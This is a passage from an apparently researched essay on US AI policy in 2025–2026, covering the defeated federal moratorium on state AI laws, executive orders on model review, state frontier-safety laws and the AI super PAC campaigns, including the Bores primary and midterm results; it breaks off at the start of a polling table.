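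The Institute for Law & AI also thought the Commerce Department could try to use the full sum to coerce states. It added that private parties could probably enforce the moratorium too, so an AI company might have been able to sue a state that the department had decided not to act against.

### Ninety-nine to one

Supporters of the moratorium said that differing state laws were slowing American companies in their race with China. Sam Altman told Cruz at a hearing that it was very hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Associated Press).

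A very large group of people and organizations with little else in common opposed the moratorium. They included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, also opposed it, as did parents whose children had died after being harmed online. One of those parents, Megan Garcia, had sued the maker of a chatbot that she said pushed her 14-year-old son to suicide.

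Cruz nearly saved the moratorium through a compromise he reached over the last weekend of June with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, whose country music industry feared AI imitations of its singers. The compromise cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws, including ones that protected children and performers. Critics pointed out that states would still have lost any rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. On Monday night Blackburn abandoned the deal, saying in a statement to MeriTalk that it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." She and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed striking the whole provision. The Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1 after four in the morning on July 1, 2025.

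The margin makes the moratorium look more hopeless than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. He said it would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and welcomed the moratorium's removal, said it had looked likely to survive only hours earlier. The Markup (2025) attributed the defeat to a handful of Republican dissenters, who were enough because the party's majority was slim and the Democrats were united.

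The vote is still some of the best evidence that reckless accelerationism helps AI safety by discrediting itself. Politicians, including many who normally dislike regulation, noticed an extreme proposal and rejected it. Steyer complained that the ban took away state protections "while offering nothing in return at the federal level." A proposal with some federal protections would have been harder to attack that way.

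The moratorium came close to passing even though governors, attorneys general, parents and AI safety advocates spent weeks attacking it, so it did not discredit itself. Anyone who had followed the advice to leave accelerationists alone would have stayed out of a fight that a few votes decided. The rejection also had little to do with catastrophic risk. The Republican dissenters talked about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. By defending the states' power to regulate AI, they also protected laws on the most advanced models, which few of them had mentioned.

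### From Congress to the courts

Republicans tried again that fall and failed again. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Center for American Progress) dates the first reports to November 17, 2025, when House leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill. Republicans were circulating new language two days later, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

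Trump then acted without Congress, signing an order on December 11, 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to list objectionable laws, and states with "onerous" ones would lose access to some of the broadband money, a smaller version of Cruz's idea. The White House promised not to go after laws that prevented fraud or protected consumers and children. On March 20, 2026, it published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws, along with legislation on child safety, intellectual property and free speech.

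An order can't repeal a state law either. Alan Butler, who heads the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, wrote that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). His group made the same objection in July, when the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act where they conflicted.

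The threats did little to slow most states. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026), the Associated Press found no sign in June 2026 that the White House had sued a state or withheld money, and legislators, including some Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before. Colorado looks like an exception. Broadband Breakfast reported that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and that Colorado replaced the act in May, before any court had ruled. Butler's group complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements." The state had other reasons to rewrite the law, which many people found burdensome, so the suits may not have been decisive.

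### What voters told the Institute for Family Studies

In January 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that had publicly opposed preemption several times, released a survey on accelerationism. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) covered almost 6,200 Americans, drawn from a national sample and from larger samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. All of these states except Michigan lean heavily Republican.

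One part of Toscano and Stone's survey bears directly on whether crude accelerationism repels people. It showed respondents quotations about AI without naming the speakers. The grandest, from Marc Andreessen, called developing AI "a moral obligation" and denied that it was a risk to fear. It did worst, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. A passage from David Sacks about cutting red tape so that American companies could win had 35% agreeing and 21% disagreeing. The mildest, from Sam Altman, was about faster scientific progress and did best, with 38% agreeing and 18% disagreeing.

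That pattern fits the reception of Andreessen's manifesto, when critics mocked him and mostly left Altman alone. It is weaker evidence than an experiment that worded one policy in two ways, because the three quotations make different claims. The third link is also untested, since nobody measured whether reading Andreessen made people more favorable to a safety law. Even his statement split the public about evenly, so revulsion was far from universal.

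On preemption, 62% wanted states to be "free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home." That wording covers the use of AI, so it does not directly measure support for regulating the companies that build the most advanced models. It also omits the usual arguments for a national standard, such as the cost of complying with 50 state laws.

Toscano and Stone also ran a randomized experiment about candidates. Each respondent considered a Democratic or Republican House candidate who held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI regulation, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. Respondents then said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties. Supporting limits on state regulation hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states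 where Trump did best, among both Republican and Democratic voters. It did not hurt them elsewhere, and Republican voters in the most Democratic states preferred candidates who supported it.

Random assignment makes the comparison between positions fairly trustworthy, but Toscano and Stone warn against taking people's predictions of their own votes too literally. A voter who has just read a question about preemption is thinking about it far more than most people do on election day. Still, the result gives Republicans in safe seats a reason to be wary of preemption, because their main electoral threat is usually a primary challenger.

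### Three state safety laws

During the federal debate, three states passed laws that fit the definition of a moderate safety proposal. If the House moratorium had become law, the states could not have enforced them before 2035.

California's SB 53, a lighter successor to the vetoed SB 1047, came first and has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires them to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million.

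Illinois's law, SB 315, borrows from both and also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it adds a requirement for an independent auditor to check every year whether a large developer is following its own policies. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such audit rule in any state. The bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes.

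Lawmakers cited federal inaction. When Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, his office said it filled a gap left by the federal government's failure to pass a sensible AI policy. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York complained in December that the federal government was lagging behind. Blackburn had made the same argument on the Senate floor, saying that the states had legislated on new technology and Congress had not. The sponsor in Illinois, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threats. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," she told the Associated Press.

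Accelerationists may have helped these laws pass by keeping Congress from acting, which left a gap for the states to fill. That would be a benefit to AI safety, but it would not depend on anyone finding accelerationists disgraceful, since a polite and reasonable lobby that blocked federal rules would have left the same gap. The timing also limits how much the moratorium can explain, because New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before the Senate vote, and California's bill grew out of a fight that had begun the year before.

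### The White House starts reviewing models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public, saying that its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems made a general release too dangerous. The next month, the US administration, which had taken office promising to remove rules, was preparing an order on federal review of new models before their release.

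Trump planned to sign the order on May 21, then postponed the ceremony, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, and from other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a version on June 2.

It is unclear how much the callers gained. Mitchell calls the May version broader than the final order, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two nearly identical. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had asked for 90 days of early access to new models, and the final order asks for 30.

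The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out a voluntary procedure. Agencies devise classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may help the government choose those partners. Trump kept the accelerationists' language, saying that his administration would "refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation," and added that nothing in the section authorized mandatory licenses, permits or preclearance.

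This brought back part of what Trump had repealed, although federal testing had never fully stopped. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had voluntary agreements to test models before release, under a process dating from the Biden administration.

The government soon acted more forcefully than the order suggested. According to 高, the Commerce Department used an export control directive in mid-June to make Anthropic take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Later that month OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, with officials approving access one by one. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking what standards it was using.

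An official said in early August that the review framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House shared the details only with the more than a dozen companies that attended a meeting on August 4. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that models anyone can download would be exempt. The administration had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about*, or by October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*.

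Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst whom 高 quotes, similarly says that participation is voluntary in name, but that a company has no real way to refuse once the White House decides its model threatens national security.

After accelerationists had spent a year fighting published rules, the companies they defended became subject to unpublished rules that officials could change at will. This resembles Leicht's forecast that politicians without a prepared policy would improvise one. These rules are a poor substitute for a moderate safety proposal because they give the public no safety plans, incident reports or audit results, and the order focuses on cyberattacks.

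### Why did the White House change course?

The defeat of the moratorium may explain part of the change. Accelerationists had sought a full moratorium while offering nothing in return, and had lost twice in Congress. Perhaps the White House learned that it needed some safety policy of its own, which could account for the March framework's pairing of preemption with protections for children. The defeat doesn't account well for an order about classified cyber testing, which none of the moratorium's main opponents had asked for.

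The coalitions for child safety and states' rights had a clearer effect. The Republican dissenters in July 2025 came from these coalitions, and the White House exempted child protection from its December action against state laws. But a secret review of AI models' hacking ability does not help parents who are worried about chatbots.

Some politicians surely also had the midterm elections in mind, and the timing fits. But if Trump had wanted credit from worried voters, he would presumably have published his framework and announced strict rules. He did neither, and in the fall he was still calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

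Mythos explains both the timing and the content of the order much better. The White House changed course soon after Anthropic's announcement, and the order addressed the danger Anthropic had described. 高 attributes the change to increasingly visible cybersecurity risks, and the newsletter binarybreakaway (2026), in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, traces the order to Mythos specifically. No official has published an account of the decision, so this remains an inference. If it is right, the White House acted because of a frightening new AI ability, and probably would have done so even if accelerationists had been tactful.

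Accelerationists' effect on the result was the opposite of what the discrediting argument predicts. Although Sacks no longer held office and his side had lost in Congress, he and his allies could apparently still get a signing ceremony postponed with a few phone calls.

### Where preemption stands

By the end of November 2026, Congress had passed no law preempting state AI rules. The demand itself had shrunk a great deal.

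| Proposal | What states would lose | What federal law would add |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Enforcement of any AI regulation for ten years | Nothing |
| Cruz and Blackburn's deal, June 2025 | Enforcement for five years, with exemptions, as a condition of broadband money | Nothing |
| House draft, June 2026 | Their own AI rules for three years | A federal framework |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Federal rules in the same areas |
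| Trahan's proposal, November 2026 | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | Federal rules as a minimum |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June 2026 draft. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes the narrower FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan then introduced on July 23, drawn from a larger package called the Great American AI Act. Its requirements grow with the size of the developer and include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The House sent the bill to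 two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Democrats take over the House in January 2027, and Trahan now wants a law that leaves stronger state rules in place.

This is the closest events in Washington have come to what the discrediting argument predicts. Obernolte, whom Toscano and Stone describe as close to the industry, is now the lead sponsor of a moderate safety proposal. OpenAI has also changed what it asks for. According to 高, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wants states such as California, New York and Illinois to pass similar safety laws so that Congress can adopt their common rules as the national standard.

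But Senate procedure could explain much of the shift. The 2025 moratorium needed only a simple majority because it was part of a budget bill. An ordinary bill needs 60 votes, so it needs support from Democrats, who would have demanded safety rules in return for preemption even if nobody had proposed a ten-year ban. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in a single national standard once three large states have their own laws.

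Accelerationists can reply that they lost votes but still achieved their main goal, if that goal was to keep Congress from imposing binding rules on the industry while models improved quickly. Nearly two years after Trump repealed Biden's order, no federal statute requires an AI developer to publish a safety plan, submit to an audit or report an incident. The FRONTIER Act has not become law, and the June order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

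The reply is partly right. State laws now bind the largest developers, and the safety plans that companies publish for California are available to everyone. The government's actions in June 2026 also showed that it could hold back a model without a new statute. Accelerationists may also be claiming too much credit, since Congress might have done nothing about AI even without them. As Blackburn complained, it had failed to pass an online privacy law. Still, the delay was real. For about a year after January 2025, neither Biden's testing requirement nor SB 53 was in force, and the first mandatory audits in Illinois will not begin until 2028.

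## The super PAC campaign against Alex Bores and the 2026 midterms

In August 2025, six weeks after the Senate struck out the moratorium on state AI laws, some of the richest accelerationists launched Leading the Future, a super PAC network with about $100 million, to change who sat in Congress. The network supports light regulation and a single national standard for AI. It backs Democrats through an arm called Think Big and Republicans through another called American Mission. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. By April 2026, the network and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

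An election tests the discrediting argument more directly than a manifesto or a Senate vote does, because voters can reject candidates accelerationists support and elect the ones they attack.

### A threat borrowed from cryptocurrency

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Piper (2026) explains in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Fairshake ran ads attacking candidates who opposed cryptocurrency or supporting their opponents. It spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California, and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York. All three lost.

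Some of the same people worked on both networks. Molly White, whose newsletter tracks the technology industry's political spending, notes that Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's longtime spokesman, also runs Leading the Future. Chris Lehane, now at OpenAI, helped set up Fairshake and discussed Leading the Future with Andreessen's firm before the network launched.

No super PAC can afford to fight every legislator who wants to regulate its industry, so Fairshake tried to defeat a few of them conspicuously enough to keep the rest quiet. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, as saying that AI super PACs also spend partly to send "a signal to other politicians". But voters can also see who is paying for a conspicuous attack, so the publicity that makes politicians take the threat seriously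 could discredit the people making it.

A day before the New York primary, Piper argued that this had already happened. She thought Fairshake had succeeded because few voters care about cryptocurrency, and that the same plan was bound to fail with AI because Americans had begun to care intensely about it.

### Public First and Anthropic's money

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded a rival network called Public First a few months after Leading the Future was formed. It favors stronger safeguards and, like Leading the Future, has an arm for each party: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, and Defending Our Values for Republicans.

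The network's best-known backer is Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the network. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others wrote AI policy, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself. The restriction may not have mattered much, since the nonprofit could use Anthropic's money for non-election work and spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

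The two networks are closer on policy than their fight suggests. According to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, both support some safeguards, and they overlap on protecting children online. They differ most over whether a national standard should override state laws. Leading the Future is therefore a fairly mild representative of reckless accelerationism, at least in its public statements. One of its funders wrote the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, but its platform does not describe risk management as an enemy of life.

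Its ads could reveal even less. An American Mission ad before the Texas primary in March 2026 called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment only as a way to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The ad did not explicitly mention AI, and Gober won the nomination. Voters who liked or disliked it were not judging accelerationism, because they had no way of knowing accelerationism was involved. In one poll, only 9% of Americans recognized Leading the Future's name, according to AllMind AI's *Crypto and AI Industries Invest Heavily in 2026 Midterms*.

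The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, also seems to have tried posing as the other side. In June 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, connected several fake social media accounts to it. One, @JonathanDoomer, presented itself as an AI critic and posted pro-China messages and memes promoting violence to stop AI. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy. Outsiders caught this within months, and they might also catch someone who impersonated an accelerationist to help AI safety.

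### The primary in New York's 12th district

In November 2025, Leading the Future announced its first major target: Alex Bores, a state legislator and former employee of the software company Palantir who was running in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Bores was the lead author of the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. The network promised to oppose politicians across the country who, in its view, played "political games" with American leadership in AI, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

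Bores lost on June 23, 2026, by about 39.1% to 35.0%. The winner, Micah Lasher, was also a state legislator and had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Unlike Bores, he supported a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies involved, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and he promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores.

Leading the Future had spent about $8 million to replace one supporter of AI regulation with another. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it would not be crazy to argue that the network should have supported Bores.

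Published figures for the money spent on Bores differ by millions of dollars.

| Source | Spent for Bores | Spent against Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Rogelberg | $19 million, all groups favoring regulation | $8 million |
| Politico | Over $18 million, of which roughly $12 million from Public First | $8 million |
| NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* | Roughly $13 million, Public First only | Roughly $8 million |
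| West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026) | Around $11 million, Public First only | $8 million |
| Sataua | About $15 million, Public First only | Over $8.1 million |

The estimates differ mostly because they count different groups. Sledge's later count of federal filings gives $21.3 million for the two networks together. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8.2 million leaves about $13 million for Public First. The remaining $6 million or so of Rogelberg's $19 million came from allied groups. One was You Can Push Back, which works mainly on AI regulation, though a cryptocurrency billionaire funds it. Another, listed on Campaign Finance Dashboard, spent $1.84 million, all of it on Bores. Its largest donor was an Anthropic researcher. If Sataua's $15 million includes this group, that would explain most of the remaining gap, though Sataua doesn't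 say so.

Sataua also reports more than $40 million in outside money for the whole race, including $10 million that former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave to a super PAC supporting Lasher. The money for and against Bores was close to even, with about $19 million helping him and $18 million paying for attacks on him or helping Lasher, who beat him.

### Did the attacks help Bores?

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favors regulation, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future entered the race. He told Axios that the backlash had brought Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat" (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). By May 21 an Emerson College poll had Bores and Lasher close together, AIChief reported. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

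The order of events supports Calvin's account. Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million on attacks before Public First made its first payment, $450,000, in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The smaller group supporting Bores received its most recent large donations in December and February, also after Leading the Future had named him as its target.

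Still, early polls mostly measure name recognition, and a serious candidate in a crowded race usually rises as voters start paying attention. Bores, who had written a well-known law and made AI regulation central to his campaign, might have gone from single digits to 20% without the attacks. Nobody can say how much of his final 35% he owed to them.

If the attacks prompted much of the $19 million that supporters spent on Bores's behalf, that spending was part of the backlash, not a rival explanation for his rise. Carson's network existed to counter Leading the Future, and it chose this race after Leading the Future did. Kovacevich thinks each side provoked the other, because Leading the Future would not exist if Anthropic had not pushed for state AI laws.

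The backlash came largely from wealthy donors who were already worried about AI, rather than from voters disgusted by accelerationists. These donors outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. If they had followed the advice to let accelerationists embarrass themselves and stayed out, voters would have seen $8 million of attacks on Bores and much less in his defense, and he would probably have finished further behind.

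The attacks could have made Bores famous, brought in his donors and still cost him the last four points. But Lasher had other advantages. He was backed by Governor Kathy Hochul, whose policy director he had been, and by the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, for whom he had once worked. Rogelberg notes that Lasher was the favorite anyway.

Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" because the race had shown how much money AI safety could raise. Kovacevich disagreed, telling Politico, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." Public First did fail to elect its candidate after spending roughly $13 million, and a seat in Congress is worth more than showing that AI safety can raise money. But the fundraising still matters, because the next politician whom Leading the Future threatens can now hope for rich allies.

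### Leading the Future changes its approach

The network was subdued for a winner. Its election-night statement did not name Bores and emphasized its support for "strong and smart guardrails" on AI, a phrase Vlasto also used when Axios asked about the result. A person familiar with the network's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack anyone else in the same way. The network still announced $600,000 that week to support Jay Feely, a Republican candidate in Arizona.

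OpenAI was moving away from the network too. Carson credited Public First with that, but the company had other reasons to soften its position. The White House had begun reviewing new models, and OpenAI was supporting mandatory federal reviews and stricter state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

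This is the best support for the discrediting argument in the race. A group that had threatened to make examples of politicians was soon talking about guardrails, and Ball, a former Trump adviser about to join OpenAI, was publicly questioning its judgment. If accelerationists themselves concluded that open attacks on safety advocates were a liability, the argument would not depend on many voters knowing who Leading the Future was. But supporting "guardrails" commits a group to little. The network still wanted a national standard that overrode state laws, and its statement did not say what the guardrails would require.

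### Money that stayed out of close races

AI groups did not press their priorities hard through November, although Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) predicted that they would. In July, according to the article, the network was holding $31 million for the fall. Sledge found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. As of October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and its network had $34 million in the bank. By the end it had spent about $10 million and had just over $20 million left.

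Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realized how much the public disliked AI. They may well be right, but a network can have other reasons to prefer safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency groups spread small sums among near-certain winners to reward loyalty and improve their win rates. A safe incumbent will also be in Congress when it votes on AI, and may remember who helped. This kind of spending gets much less attention than an attack on Bores, so it does little to discredit the people behind it.

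AI money had a poor record in the notable races it reached. The table combines results from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), and includes some primary spending. Alliance for a Better Future, which appears four times, is a conservative AI group outside the two main networks.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from American Mission and a pro-data-center group | Annie Andrews (D) won, 51.1% to 46.7% |
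| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R), from American Mission | Flint conceded to Sam Forstag (D), who led 51.5% to 45.7% |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her, from the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout conceded to Don Davis (D), who led 50.1% to 46.8% |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D), from Think Big; $857,000 for Scott Singer (R), from Public First | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
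| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First; $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), from You Can Push Back | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), from Public First | Shomari Figures (D) won |
| Nebraska Senate | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), from Public First | Ricketts beat Dan Osborn, an independent, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Abdul El-Sayed (D) won |
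| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Troy Jackson (D) won |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Josh Turek (D) won |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Adam Hamilton (D) won |

The AI industry spent more in South Carolina than on any other competitive general election race, nearly $4.1 million by White's count. Andrews attacked her opponent over the industry's support, calling her "Data Center Darline". Unlike the ad for Gober in Texas, this made the industry's involvement something voters could hold against a candidate. But the nickname was about data centers, which voters had their own reasons to dislike, rather than reckless AI development.

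Party explains the results in the table much better than AI policy does. Democrats won every race except Nebraska, where the Republican's main opponent was an independent. In Florida, the Democrat supported by Leading the Future beat the Republican supported by Public First, the opposite of what a revolt against accelerationists would produce. Public First's candidate also lost in Alabama. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, notes that the country was a little over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested before the election. An error that large could by itself account for several of these results.

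Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That description fits what happened in South Carolina, but Public First had also spent more than $1.8 million supporting Singer and Marques, who both lost.

### Taking cryptocurrency out of the totals

White's headline figure of $250 million overstates the AI industry's defeat, because cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million of it. AI groups spent roughly $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The side with cryptocurrency or AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been decided when White first counted, and the two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side.

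Most of that was cryptocurrency money too. The cryptocurrency industry spent more than $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won anyway. The sums White lists for the nine losses add up to about $69 million from cryptocurrency and $7 million from AI. Of the AI money, nearly $1 million came from Public First and about $2 million from Alliance for a Better Future. Groups aligned with Leading the Future spent the remaining roughly $4 million, all of it in South Carolina.

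Brown's victory also weakens Piper's explanation. If Fairshake's method works because voters ignore cryptocurrency, it should have worked against Brown in 2026 as it seemed to in 2024. Perhaps the method never worked as well as people thought. In 2024 Brown was a Democrat running in a state that Trump won easily, and he might have lost even if Fairshake had not spent $40 million against him. In 2026 he ran in a year that favored Democrats. Leading the Future may have copied a strategy that got much of its reputation from a favorable election.

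White complains that neither industry talks as if it had lost. A Fairshake spokesman claimed that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. An overall win rate for Leading the Future would be misleading in the same way, since most of its general election money also went to safe seats. NOTUS counted the Bores primary among Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election, but the network declined to celebrate it.

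### Are legislators still afraid?

Even if accelerationist donors lost every race they spent money on, that would not show that voters wanted AI safety laws. In research by the polling firm Blue Rose, AI rose in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39, according to Rogelberg. Voters who dislike AI can still vote on the cost of living and elect a legislator who has never thought about safety audits. The results matter more for how they influence what politicians think they can do without losing their seats.

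Calvin said that Leading the Future had entered the Bores race as "a genuinely frightening force" but that politicians didn't seem to fear it much afterward. He has an interest in saying so, because legislators who fear the super PAC are less likely to support AI rules. Legislators' actions are better evidence, and some of them support his claim. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to. He then attacked AI super PAC money in his campaign for the Utah Senate and won in the same week that Bores lost. The rise in state AI bills in 2026 also suggests that the super PACs did not frighten many state legislators.

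The evidence from Washington is harder to interpret. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, explained the 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium by saying that people "want to be protected from abuse", according to Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. But that vote came before Leading the Future existed, so it cannot show whether the network frightened anyone. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after Bores lost, but this is weak evidence of defiance because Leading the Future had spent about $259,000 supporting Obernolte. The network may be able to accept a bill that limits what states can do while adding some federal safety rules.

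Fear of a super PAC mostly affects what politicians choose not to do. A member of Congress who decides against sponsoring a safety bill has no reason to announce it, so nobody can count the bills that a threat prevented. Piper's claim that Fairshake probably made many candidates hesitant about regulating cryptocurrency is therefore an inference, and so is Calvin's claim that the fear has gone.

The risk to a legislator also depends on whether Public First could repeat what it did for Bores. Kovacevich doubted that either side would fight like that again. Leading the Future has $20 million left, enough for two more campaigns of that size, and its opponents would need $38 million to spend as much on each as they did on Bores. A better test will come after January 2027, when Trahan's plan to let states keep stronger AI laws will need sponsors from competitive districts.

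## Public opposition to data centers and fast AI development

Voters in 2026 had reasons to dislike AI that had little to do with what accelerationists said. Data centers, the warehouse-sized buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, use land and power no matter who campaigns for them. If Americans turned against AI because of what they saw and paid for, they would have done so without an accelerationist manifesto or super PAC, and accelerationists deserve little credit.

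The timing of poll results helps separate the two explanations. If crude accelerationism repelled people, hostility should have grown as accelerationists became better known and more powerful, whereas it should have followed construction and costs if those were the cause.

### Most of the worry came early

Americans were once fairly relaxed about AI. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports a survey, taken several years before e/acc existed, in which 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. By November 2021, six months before Verdon announced e/acc, people were warier, at least about AI in their own lives. In a Pew Research Center survey that month, 37% said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, while 18% said they were more excited than concerned.

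Pew has asked the question every year since, and its *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the full series. Other pollsters have shorter series on their own questions. The table's YouGov figures come from Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), and its Gallup and Bentley University figures come from Semafor. The Annenberg Public Policy Center published its two surveys as *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* and *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

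| Pollster | Answer | Share giving it |
|---|---|---|
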